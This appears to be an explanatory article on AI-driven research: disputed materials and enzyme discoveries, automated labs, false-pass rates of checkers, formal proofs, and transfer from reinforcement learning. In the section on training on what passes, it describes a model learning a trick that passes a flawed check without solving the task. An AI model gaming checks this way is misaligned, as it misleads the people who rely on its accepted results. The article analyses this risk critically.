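where θ is the angle between the beam and the planes, and n is a whole number. With a wavelength of 1.54 Å, planes 3.77 Å apart give an angle of 11.8°. The beam turns through twice that, so the detector records a line at 23.6°. The positions of the lines reveal the spacings, and their heights depend on which atoms lie where. Researchers calculate the pattern for a proposed structure, then adjust the structure until the two patterns match as well as possible.

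Two different structures can produce nearly the same X-ray diffraction pattern. For example, two metals may alternate regularly between sites in an ordered crystal, or share those sites at random in a disordered one. The regular alternation adds faint extra lines to the pattern, whose strength depends roughly on the square of the difference between the two metals' electron counts. Molybdenum has 42 electrons and iridium 77, a difference of 35. Iron has 26 and cobalt 27, so the extra lines from ordering iron and cobalt would be about 1,200 times weaker than those from ordering molybdenum and iridium, and could easily disappear in the noise.

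The calculations behind A-Lab's targets predict only ordered crystals. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that about two-thirds of the claimed compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions. Other researchers had already reported most of the rest. According to Chemistry World's summary, the re-examination found no new materials.

A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the other 40 patterns by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion in 36 cases and finding four inconclusive. The official count is now 36 successes from 57 targets, and some of those successes are partly disordered versions of the targets.

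The critics would count such a version as a different material from the predicted one, which explains much of the remaining disagreement. The correction makes a reasonable case that robots can carry out and interpret syntheses with little help. It does not support the claim of discovery, because a material that is new to the platform may have been known to chemists for decades.

### Thirty-four predictions in the furnace

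In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard to other databases of the same kind. They chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three public databases lists as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc.

| What the sample turned out to contain | Number of targets |
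|---|---|
| A structure that a database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure of the same compound | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row are clear discoveries. Two were already in the literature, and the other has a structure type that chemists knew from a closely related compound. The team had tried to exclude known compounds, but it relied mainly on database labels. One label marks a compound as theoretical even though the standard archive of measured crystals contains it.

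Heat may explain why many of the samples were disordered. Random mixing becomes more favourable as the temperature rises, and the stability calculations leave this effect out. One target contained hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, and a database predicted that the ordered crystal would be more stable than its rivals by 12 meV per atom. The team held this sample at 1,000 °C for a week. At that temperature, ideal random mixing of the molybdenum and iridium lowers the free energy by about 38 meV per atom. The X-ray pattern showed no sign of order between those two metals.

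An existing program that uses only a compound's formula to predict how likely it is to be disordered would have helped as a quick filter. It gave nine of the ten disordered versions a probability above 50%, and none of the six successes more than 20%. But several compounds with a probability of about 1% still failed by separating into other substances.

A failure in the arc furnace is weaker evidence than a success, because another method might produce the compound. The success rate also depends heavily on which compounds are chosen, so no single rate applies to all of these predictions. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a chemical family whose rules were well understood, and another that made none of 15 outside that family.

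### GPT-5 and a robotic biology laboratory

In biology, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Researchers extract the working contents of bacteria, a liquid called lysate, and add DNA that encodes the protein, along with amino acids, salts and sources of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so the best proportions are hard to predict.

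In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates of 384 small wells, each testing 78 mixtures four times. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots ran the reactions, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow of a fluorescent protein to determine how much of it each mixture had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

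In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had achieved in 2025. Yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre, and these figures imply that the cost of a litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,283.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. The laboratory's protocol, not GPT-5, set both amounts in advance. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts, but not entirely on its own. Performance jumped after the staff, halfway through, improved the DNA and the lysate and gave the model internet access and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Comparing GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program on the same robots would have shown how much the model itself added.

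The baseline also came from another laboratory's published figures, and yields in this field vary with the equipment. Of twelve other proteins tested, six appeared on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the gain still has to be shown for other proteins and other cell-free systems.

Smith and colleagues also tried a check that needed no experiment. In the early rounds, a second language model played the part of a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so there was no clear sign that the scores predicted anything.

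Experiments can still give clear answers when the question is narrow. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed 1,320 small proteins to stick to 15 targets, and that two outside companies found that 354 of them (27%) did. The usual rate is 10 to 15%. Claude's design sessions lasted one or two days, while laboratory tests of such designs take weeks. The measurements for a sixteenth target were unusable because it clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. Binding its target is also only a protein's first step towards becoming a drug.

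### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's best-known claim in biology was much less definite. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and selected 20 for closer study.

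One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has similar repeats. Anthropic called the new system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claim concerns the repeats and a second protein of unknown function.

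The laboratory work so far establishes little about what ART does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that Anthropic's scientists first found in data from a 2022 experiment that the repeats produce small RNA molecules during infection. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system can edit genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless said the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

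Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen questioned whether the discovery was new. His group had studied the system for four years and entered its findings into Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses into a private Claude account. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

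Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work, and says he could not prove that it had. He suggests that information about his work may have reached the model in training, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the company implies. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, so even a short instruction from them could carry a lot of expertise.

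If Mestre is right about the overlap, the pattern is more likely to be real, because his group found it too, but Anthropic has a weaker claim to have found it first. Further experiments could show what ART does, but establishing how Claude came to notice it would require records of training data and conversations, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

### Kosmos and the weakest statements

Other research agents work on data that scientists have already collected. Edison Scientific released one called Kosmos in November 2025. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads papers, writes and runs code, and produces a report with citations to the code or literature behind its statements. Its developers asked outside scientists to grade 102 statements from three reports. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

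| Kind of statement | What a grader can do | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeat the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Read the source | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The overall figure is 79.4%, but the rate drops in the last row, interpretation, where a reader most needs help. That row has only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The drop does not prove that a weak check causes errors, since interpretation is also harder than repeating a calculation. The grades for interpretation are also less dependable, because an expert who rejects an interpretation may be wrong, and often only a new experiment could settle it.

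Edison also warns that Kosmos tends to pursue results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. An agent that runs many analyses will find some statistically significant results by chance.

### Seventy-one patients and twelve weeks

Drug trials are among the slowest checks. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule against it, now called rentosertib. The company says this took about 18 months, and it named the molecule as its candidate in early 2021. In late 2024 it announced the first results from a trial in patients, and *Nature Medicine* published them in full in June 2025.

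That trial enrolled 71 patients in China and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Its main endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had any adverse event during treatment. Adverse events occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on the placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest dose.

The more hopeful result was for a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, which is how much air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 on the placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at between −10 and 250 millilitres. The drug may therefore work well, but the trial cannot rule out that it has no effect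 on lung capacity.

Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many patients. The two main trials of nintedanib, an established drug for the same disease, together enrolled just over 1,000 people and followed them for a year. Even a precise measurement of lung capacity only partly shows whether a drug helps patients live longer and breathe more easily, which is what they mainly want.

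### What robots can't speed up

Automation lets a laboratory run more tests in a given time. Robots can fill thousands of wells in a day, and a laboratory can increase that number by buying more robots. But each round of GPT-5's experiments depended on the results of the last, and more robots would not have made a 20-hour reaction finish sooner. Likewise, a trial that has to follow each patient for a year takes at least a year, however quickly a computer designed the drug.

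Repeating a measurement doesn't help either when the result is ambiguous. If the ordered and disordered models of a crystal predict indistinguishable X-ray patterns, a robot can measure the sample a thousand times without showing which model is right. A different measurement can sometimes distinguish them. Iron and cobalt, for example, scatter neutrons very differently, but only a few dozen facilities worldwide have suitable beams.

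Fast screening can also favour the wrong candidates if the test conditions differ from those of eventual use. Ginkgo's robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, where oxygen is scarce, and the team retested the best ones in larger tubes. The mixture that was cheapest in the tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 in the wells, the lowest well yield of the six finalists the team lists.

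## Why does the quality of the check set the pace?

A laboratory can test only as many ideas as its time and materials allow. In mathematics and programming, a computer can generate and check thousands of candidates in a day. How much this helps depends on the share of candidates that are right, p, and on the false-pass rate, f. If the checker passes every right candidate, the share of accepted results that are right is

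p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the right candidates, and the denominator adds the wrong ones that slip through. The table applies the formula to 10,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates that are right (p) | False-pass rate (f) | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| 5% | 10% | 500 | 950 | 34% |
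| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | About 100 | 9% |

The checker in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but the results it accepts are much less likely to be right because right candidates are so rare, as they usually are for hard problems. If only one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a user wants 99% of accepted results to be right, the checker can pass at most about one in every 100,000 wrong candidates.

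Generating more candidates does not change these shares. Ten times as many in the last row would produce about 100 right results and 1,000 wrong ones, mixed together. The leaky check does save work, because a reader would go through about 11 accepted candidates for each right one, instead of 1,000 unchecked ones. But someone still has to read the accepted candidates or apply a stricter check.

### Three hundred attempts at one theorem

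Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If the checker is exact, it identifies any successful attempt, and the failures waste only computing time.

A leaky checker gives a much worse return on the same attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when the user picks at random from whatever the checker accepts. If every right answer passes, an attempt passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, and the chance of a right answer after N attempts is

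(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the checker has accepted anything. It approaches 1 as N grows, but p/s, the same share as in the first formula, stays fixed. With p and f both at 1%, that share is about 50%.

| Attempts | Chance of a right answer, exact check | Chance of a right answer, 1% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |
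| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 50% |

After ten attempts the leak hardly matters, because usually neither checker has accepted anything yet. A small trial therefore makes it easy to overrate a leaky check.

Wrong answers can also do harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs and checked them with a small set of tests. They then used a larger set to find faulty programs that had passed. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the small set contained only whole numbers.

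The team then assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good. On that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing cost nothing. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the harm is great enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

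### When attempts fail together

The 95% figure also depends on the attempts being independent, which they often are not. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of success per attempt on half of its problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but with 300 attempts at each problem it will solve only about half of them.

Iyengar's measurements show the same effect. On 128 problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark, the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

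A second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding Google's Gemma-7B raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if the two models had failed independently.

Right answers can be hard to pick out even when a model produces them. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 attempts per problem and found many problems for which right answers were rare, so taking the most common answer fails. On MATH, Iyengar reports that a majority vote over Llama's answers stays near 43%. With enough attempts, though, the model produces at least one right answer to 98% of the problems. An exact check would find those rare answers.

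Asking several AI judges does not necessarily stop wrong answers from passing either, because the judges' errors overlap. In another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts did help, adding 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 candidates per question. Voting reinforces the verdict that most judges already tend to give, so it works only if most of them reject the typical wrong answer.

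More thorough checking has limits too. When Nie and colleagues had OSVerify, their AI referee, split proofs into smaller and smaller pieces, the share of wrong proofs it caught rose at first and then levelled off.

A false-pass rate measured on one model can also be far too low for a better model that arrives later. Iyengar found that the basic tests in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so simple tests miss more of them. The strong model is still the better choice. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with about 97% of the strong model's.

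Language models have similar trouble judging answers from strong models. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), on reasoning questions in ordinary language, both a weak and a strong verifier rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers from the strongest model tested. Lean, by contrast, checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it.

### Training on what passes

Accepted results also affect what later models learn. A developer can reward a model each time the checker accepts an answer, or collect the accepted answers and train on them. With p at 5% and f at 10%, about two-thirds of the accepted answers would be wrong, and the model would learn to imitate the wrong answers too.

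Training a model on a flawed check can raise the false-pass rate, whereas repeated sampling leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model sometimes uses a sound method that passes 5% of the time, and sometimes a trick that passes 10% of the time without solving the task. The trick yields twice as much reward per attempt, so training makes it more common. Stroebl and colleagues warn about both mislabelled data and learned tricks, though they did not test either in training.

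An exact check avoids both problems as long as the formal statement is the intended one. In 2025 Jason Wei proposed a general rule, verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and if solutions can be checked quickly, many at once and with little noise, and ranked by quality. Under these conditions a model can make many adjustments in training, and each one carries a lot of information. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can calculate the exact size of the outer hexagon for any valid arrangement, so it can tell immediately whether a change was an improvement.

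Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because researchers favour benchmarks that are easy to score, which leaves few hard-to-score ones for comparison.

Factoring shows why the rule is limited to "solvable" tasks. Factors are easy to check, but finding those of a very large number can be impractical. Factoring also fails the last of Wei's conditions, because a number close to a factor is no better a guess than any other wrong number. The rule cannot be used to predict which easily checked tasks will turn out like the hexagons and which like factoring.

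In August, METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at seven problems with a numerical score and found no clear acceleration in any of them, although the rule should work best on such problems. The seven included chess software, file compression and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply matrices. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a claimed improvement to the matrix limit, so the trend for that problem may change.

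By contrast, discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. METR suggests several reasons for the difference, including that people spent more on looking for flaws and that AI companies kept their own optimisations secret. Slow public progress does not refute Wei's rule, which is about how easily AI can be trained, but it does show that a precise score that is easy to compute does not guarantee fast progress.

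AI systems also don't improve equally in all checkable fields. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, but only 164 on the equivalent index for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Both fields have good automatic checks, so the gap must have other causes, such as each company's choice of training data.

Some skills have improved without exact checks. Language models learned to translate and to write fluent prose largely by imitating human text, though no program can verify that a paragraph is good. Deep Think, writing in prose, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together had solved four the year before.

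Deep Think's result shows that a model can do well at mathematics without a formal check on every step. Checks may still have mattered, because developers often train reasoning models on answers that some checker has accepted. Wei is probably right that easy checking helps a great deal, but "proportional" is too strong.

### From sixteen years to one day

Generating results faster does little good if people then have to check them by hand. The proof of the Kepler conjecture is the best-known example of how slow checking can be. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof, which combined a long text with extensive computer calculations, in August 1998. Hales (2024) reports in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the twelve referees worked for years, then gave up exhausted. The full proof appeared in print nearly eight years after submission, and the journal adopted a policy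 of not checking the computer part of such proofs line by line.

Hales was frustrated by the delay and started a project to write the proof in a formal language. His international team finished in 2014, 16 years after he announced the proof. By comparison, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day of its release in November 2026.

The comparison is unfair to the Kepler team, because Alpöge released a proof that was already in formal language. Once Hales's team had reached the same point, a laptop could check the main part in about five hours. The calculations took longer, with one set of inequalities needing about 5,000 processor-hours, but many processors could share that work. Writing the formal proof was the slow part. A 2005 rule of thumb was that a person needed 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook.

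AI has changed that. Math, Inc. (2026), which builds formalisation software, says its system Gauss took three weeks to complete a formal proof about sphere packing in higher dimensions. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in September that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Formal proof | Finished | Lines of code | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, mainly by people | 2014 | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
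| Sphere packing in higher dimensions, completed by Gauss | February 2026 | About 200,000 | Three weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, by Claude | September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |

Line counts are a poor measure of achievement, since AI-written proofs can be far longer than necessary. Time is a better measure, but it leaves out cost. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook assumes that a page of research is 20 times as hard to formalise as a textbook page. By that estimate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken people 132,800 hours to formalise, while the Lean version took the company 17 hours. One of Cook's readers guessed that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If both estimates are right, the work was thousands of times faster but cost about a thirteenth as much.

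### More papers than referees

Most mathematics papers still have no formal proof, and AI is helping to produce more of them. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Some of that rise may reflect authors disclosing their use of AI more often, rather than using it more. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers in which only about one in 40 of those suspected of involving AI writing tools included a disclosure. The Leiden Declaration, which includes a request that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, appeared in June, between Epoch's two figures.

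The number of papers does not depend on disclosure. METR counted 377 new preprints in combinatorics in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with an average of 368 a month in 2025. If referees could handle no more than the 2025 rate, July alone would leave 375 papers waiting. The Indian Express reports that Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to giving researchers the "unpaid labour" of checking proofs that may not have been written for human readers.

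AI can increase the number of papers in a field even when nobody can check them quickly. A reader commenting on *HEP-TH and AI*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, points to a takeoff in theoretical physics preprints between April and May, although few of those papers have anything like a Lean proof. Machine-learning research has plenty of numerical scores, but the economics blogger paulgp finds that its preprints grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. The quality of the check affects how soon other researchers can safely build on a paper.

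### What a free check would still leave

Even with an instant, perfect check, researchers would still have to decide which questions to ask. Mathematicians quoted in an article that Currier reposted warn that companies may favour questions that suit AI methods over those whose answers would deepen understanding. In security research, the number of results can rise faster than their importance. According to METR, by late June 2026 people had credited AI with 15 of the year's 36 reported flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program. Twelve of those 15 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

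Explaining a proof is slow too. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. The Kepler project produced both a proof and understanding, partly because it was so slow. Hales says that until shortly before the end, improving the mathematics always advanced the formal proof more than translating what he had. He replaced the original way of dividing up space with a simpler one and wrote a book about the new argument. Nobody had to understand the Riemann proof that well before Lean accepted it, so mathematicians are only now working out how to explain it.

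Using a result takes further work, and the benefit is limited by how much of the overall process the result improves. METR quotes Google DeepMind's report that AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. By those figures, the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have left the other 95% unchanged.

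## Does skill at checkable problems carry over to other work?

Training on problems that a program can check has made AI models very good at mathematics, but most work can't be checked this way. Training on mathematics might still make a model better at that work, an effect called transfer. If there is little transfer, developers have to find a separate way to train each skill, and progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

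The cleanest way to measure transfer is to train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same tests. Researchers have done this with small open models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

### Training with an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model repeatedly writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. After each round, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

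In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the models wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and the software adjusts the model accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that round. The method therefore depends on problems that the model can solve some of the time.

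The main alternative is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model writes solutions, and a weaker model trains to reproduce them piece by piece.

### A model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. For imitation, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, the team supplied only the final answers. The table gives scores in per cent.

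| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
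| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both made the model much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its scores on all eight other tests, while imitation lowered them on six.

The largest gain outside mathematics, on ACPBench, is probably misleading. The test uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the untrained model's score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. The model must often have failed to answer in the expected form, and either kind of training could fix that without improving its planning. On the three next most comparable tests (GPQA, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA), reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points and imitation 0.9. Those averages are a more believable estimate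 of how much the improvement in reasoning transferred.

Imitation may do damage because it changes the model so much. Huan and colleagues compared the tokens (fragments of text) that each trained model chose with the original model's ranking of them. Asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement chose 14 tokens that the original would not have ranked first, while the model trained by imitation chose 158, many of them words it habitually used in mathematics, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". A model trained by reinforcement learns from text it wrote itself, so the training is less likely to change how it writes emails.

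*Breaking Barriers*, another experiment from 2025, found no such benefit. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy rose by 1.74 percentage points in mathematics and fell by 0.31 in other subjects. The gap widened as training continued. The 0.31-point loss is small, so the result is better evidence against a general benefit than for serious harm.

Some of the apparent transfer from training on mathematics may have little to do with mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same recipe, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The most likely explanation is that both kinds of training brought out skills the models already had.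 Training on chat and checkable prompts together kept the gains in mathematics and gave most of the available improvement in open-ended conversation.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements also improved on MATH-500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Most of the first jump came from learning to present answers in the required form. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer, though only from one kind of mathematics to another.

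### Six kinds of problem

Cheng and colleagues tested whether skill carries over between six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time, then tested each model on all six.

Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training examples came from another subject. They improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they had trained on that subject itself. The researchers suggest that the original models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement training could bring those skills out. Training in other subjects helped with easy programming exercises but made little difference to competition-level ones.

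Two 32-billion-parameter models show how uneven the results can be. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, and the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the other model 45.2%. The real gap in reasoning is probably smaller, because a score near zero suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero often used the wrong format. The test gives credit for partly correct answers, so even random guesses in the right format should earn some.

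Training a model on harder mathematics can make it worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval's simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Training on a mix of examples from all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. So a company that wants a generally useful model has little reason to rely on transfer from mathematics if it can also check answers in other subjects.

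### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, it cannot create skill in a field where the model had none before this training.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

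*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models did better when given many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning does not enable a model to solve problems that the original could not already solve given enough attempts. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger one can, so imitation may be the better method for adding new skills, even though it damaged other skills in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

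Several studies from 2026 support this conclusion, though on small models or samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and got right after it. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The study also found that short training mostly improved the formatting of answers, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

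*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar test of a 14-billion-parameter model and calls the result "decisive". Training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more problems. The test had only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a difference of one or two problems is weak evidence.

Evidence on the other side comes from problems the original model seemed unable to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems became solvable during reinforcement learning even though the original model had failed all 256 attempts at them.

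They also explain why pass@256 often fails to rise. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Making it more reliable on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, yet most ordinary training goes into such problems. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's. A model can still learn from some of these problems. If it succeeds 3% of the time, it will fail eight times in a row in about 78% of cases, but training can reinforce an occasional later success.

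The model's earlier training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 when it began before the model had seen worked solutions to the same problems. The researchers suggest that other experiments start reinforcement learning too late, after the model has learned the solutions by imitation. Cheng and colleagues found that the results also depended on model size and subject. On AIME, their trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind the original at around 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one stayed ahead of its original throughout. On zebra puzzles, both trained models could solve problems the originals could not.

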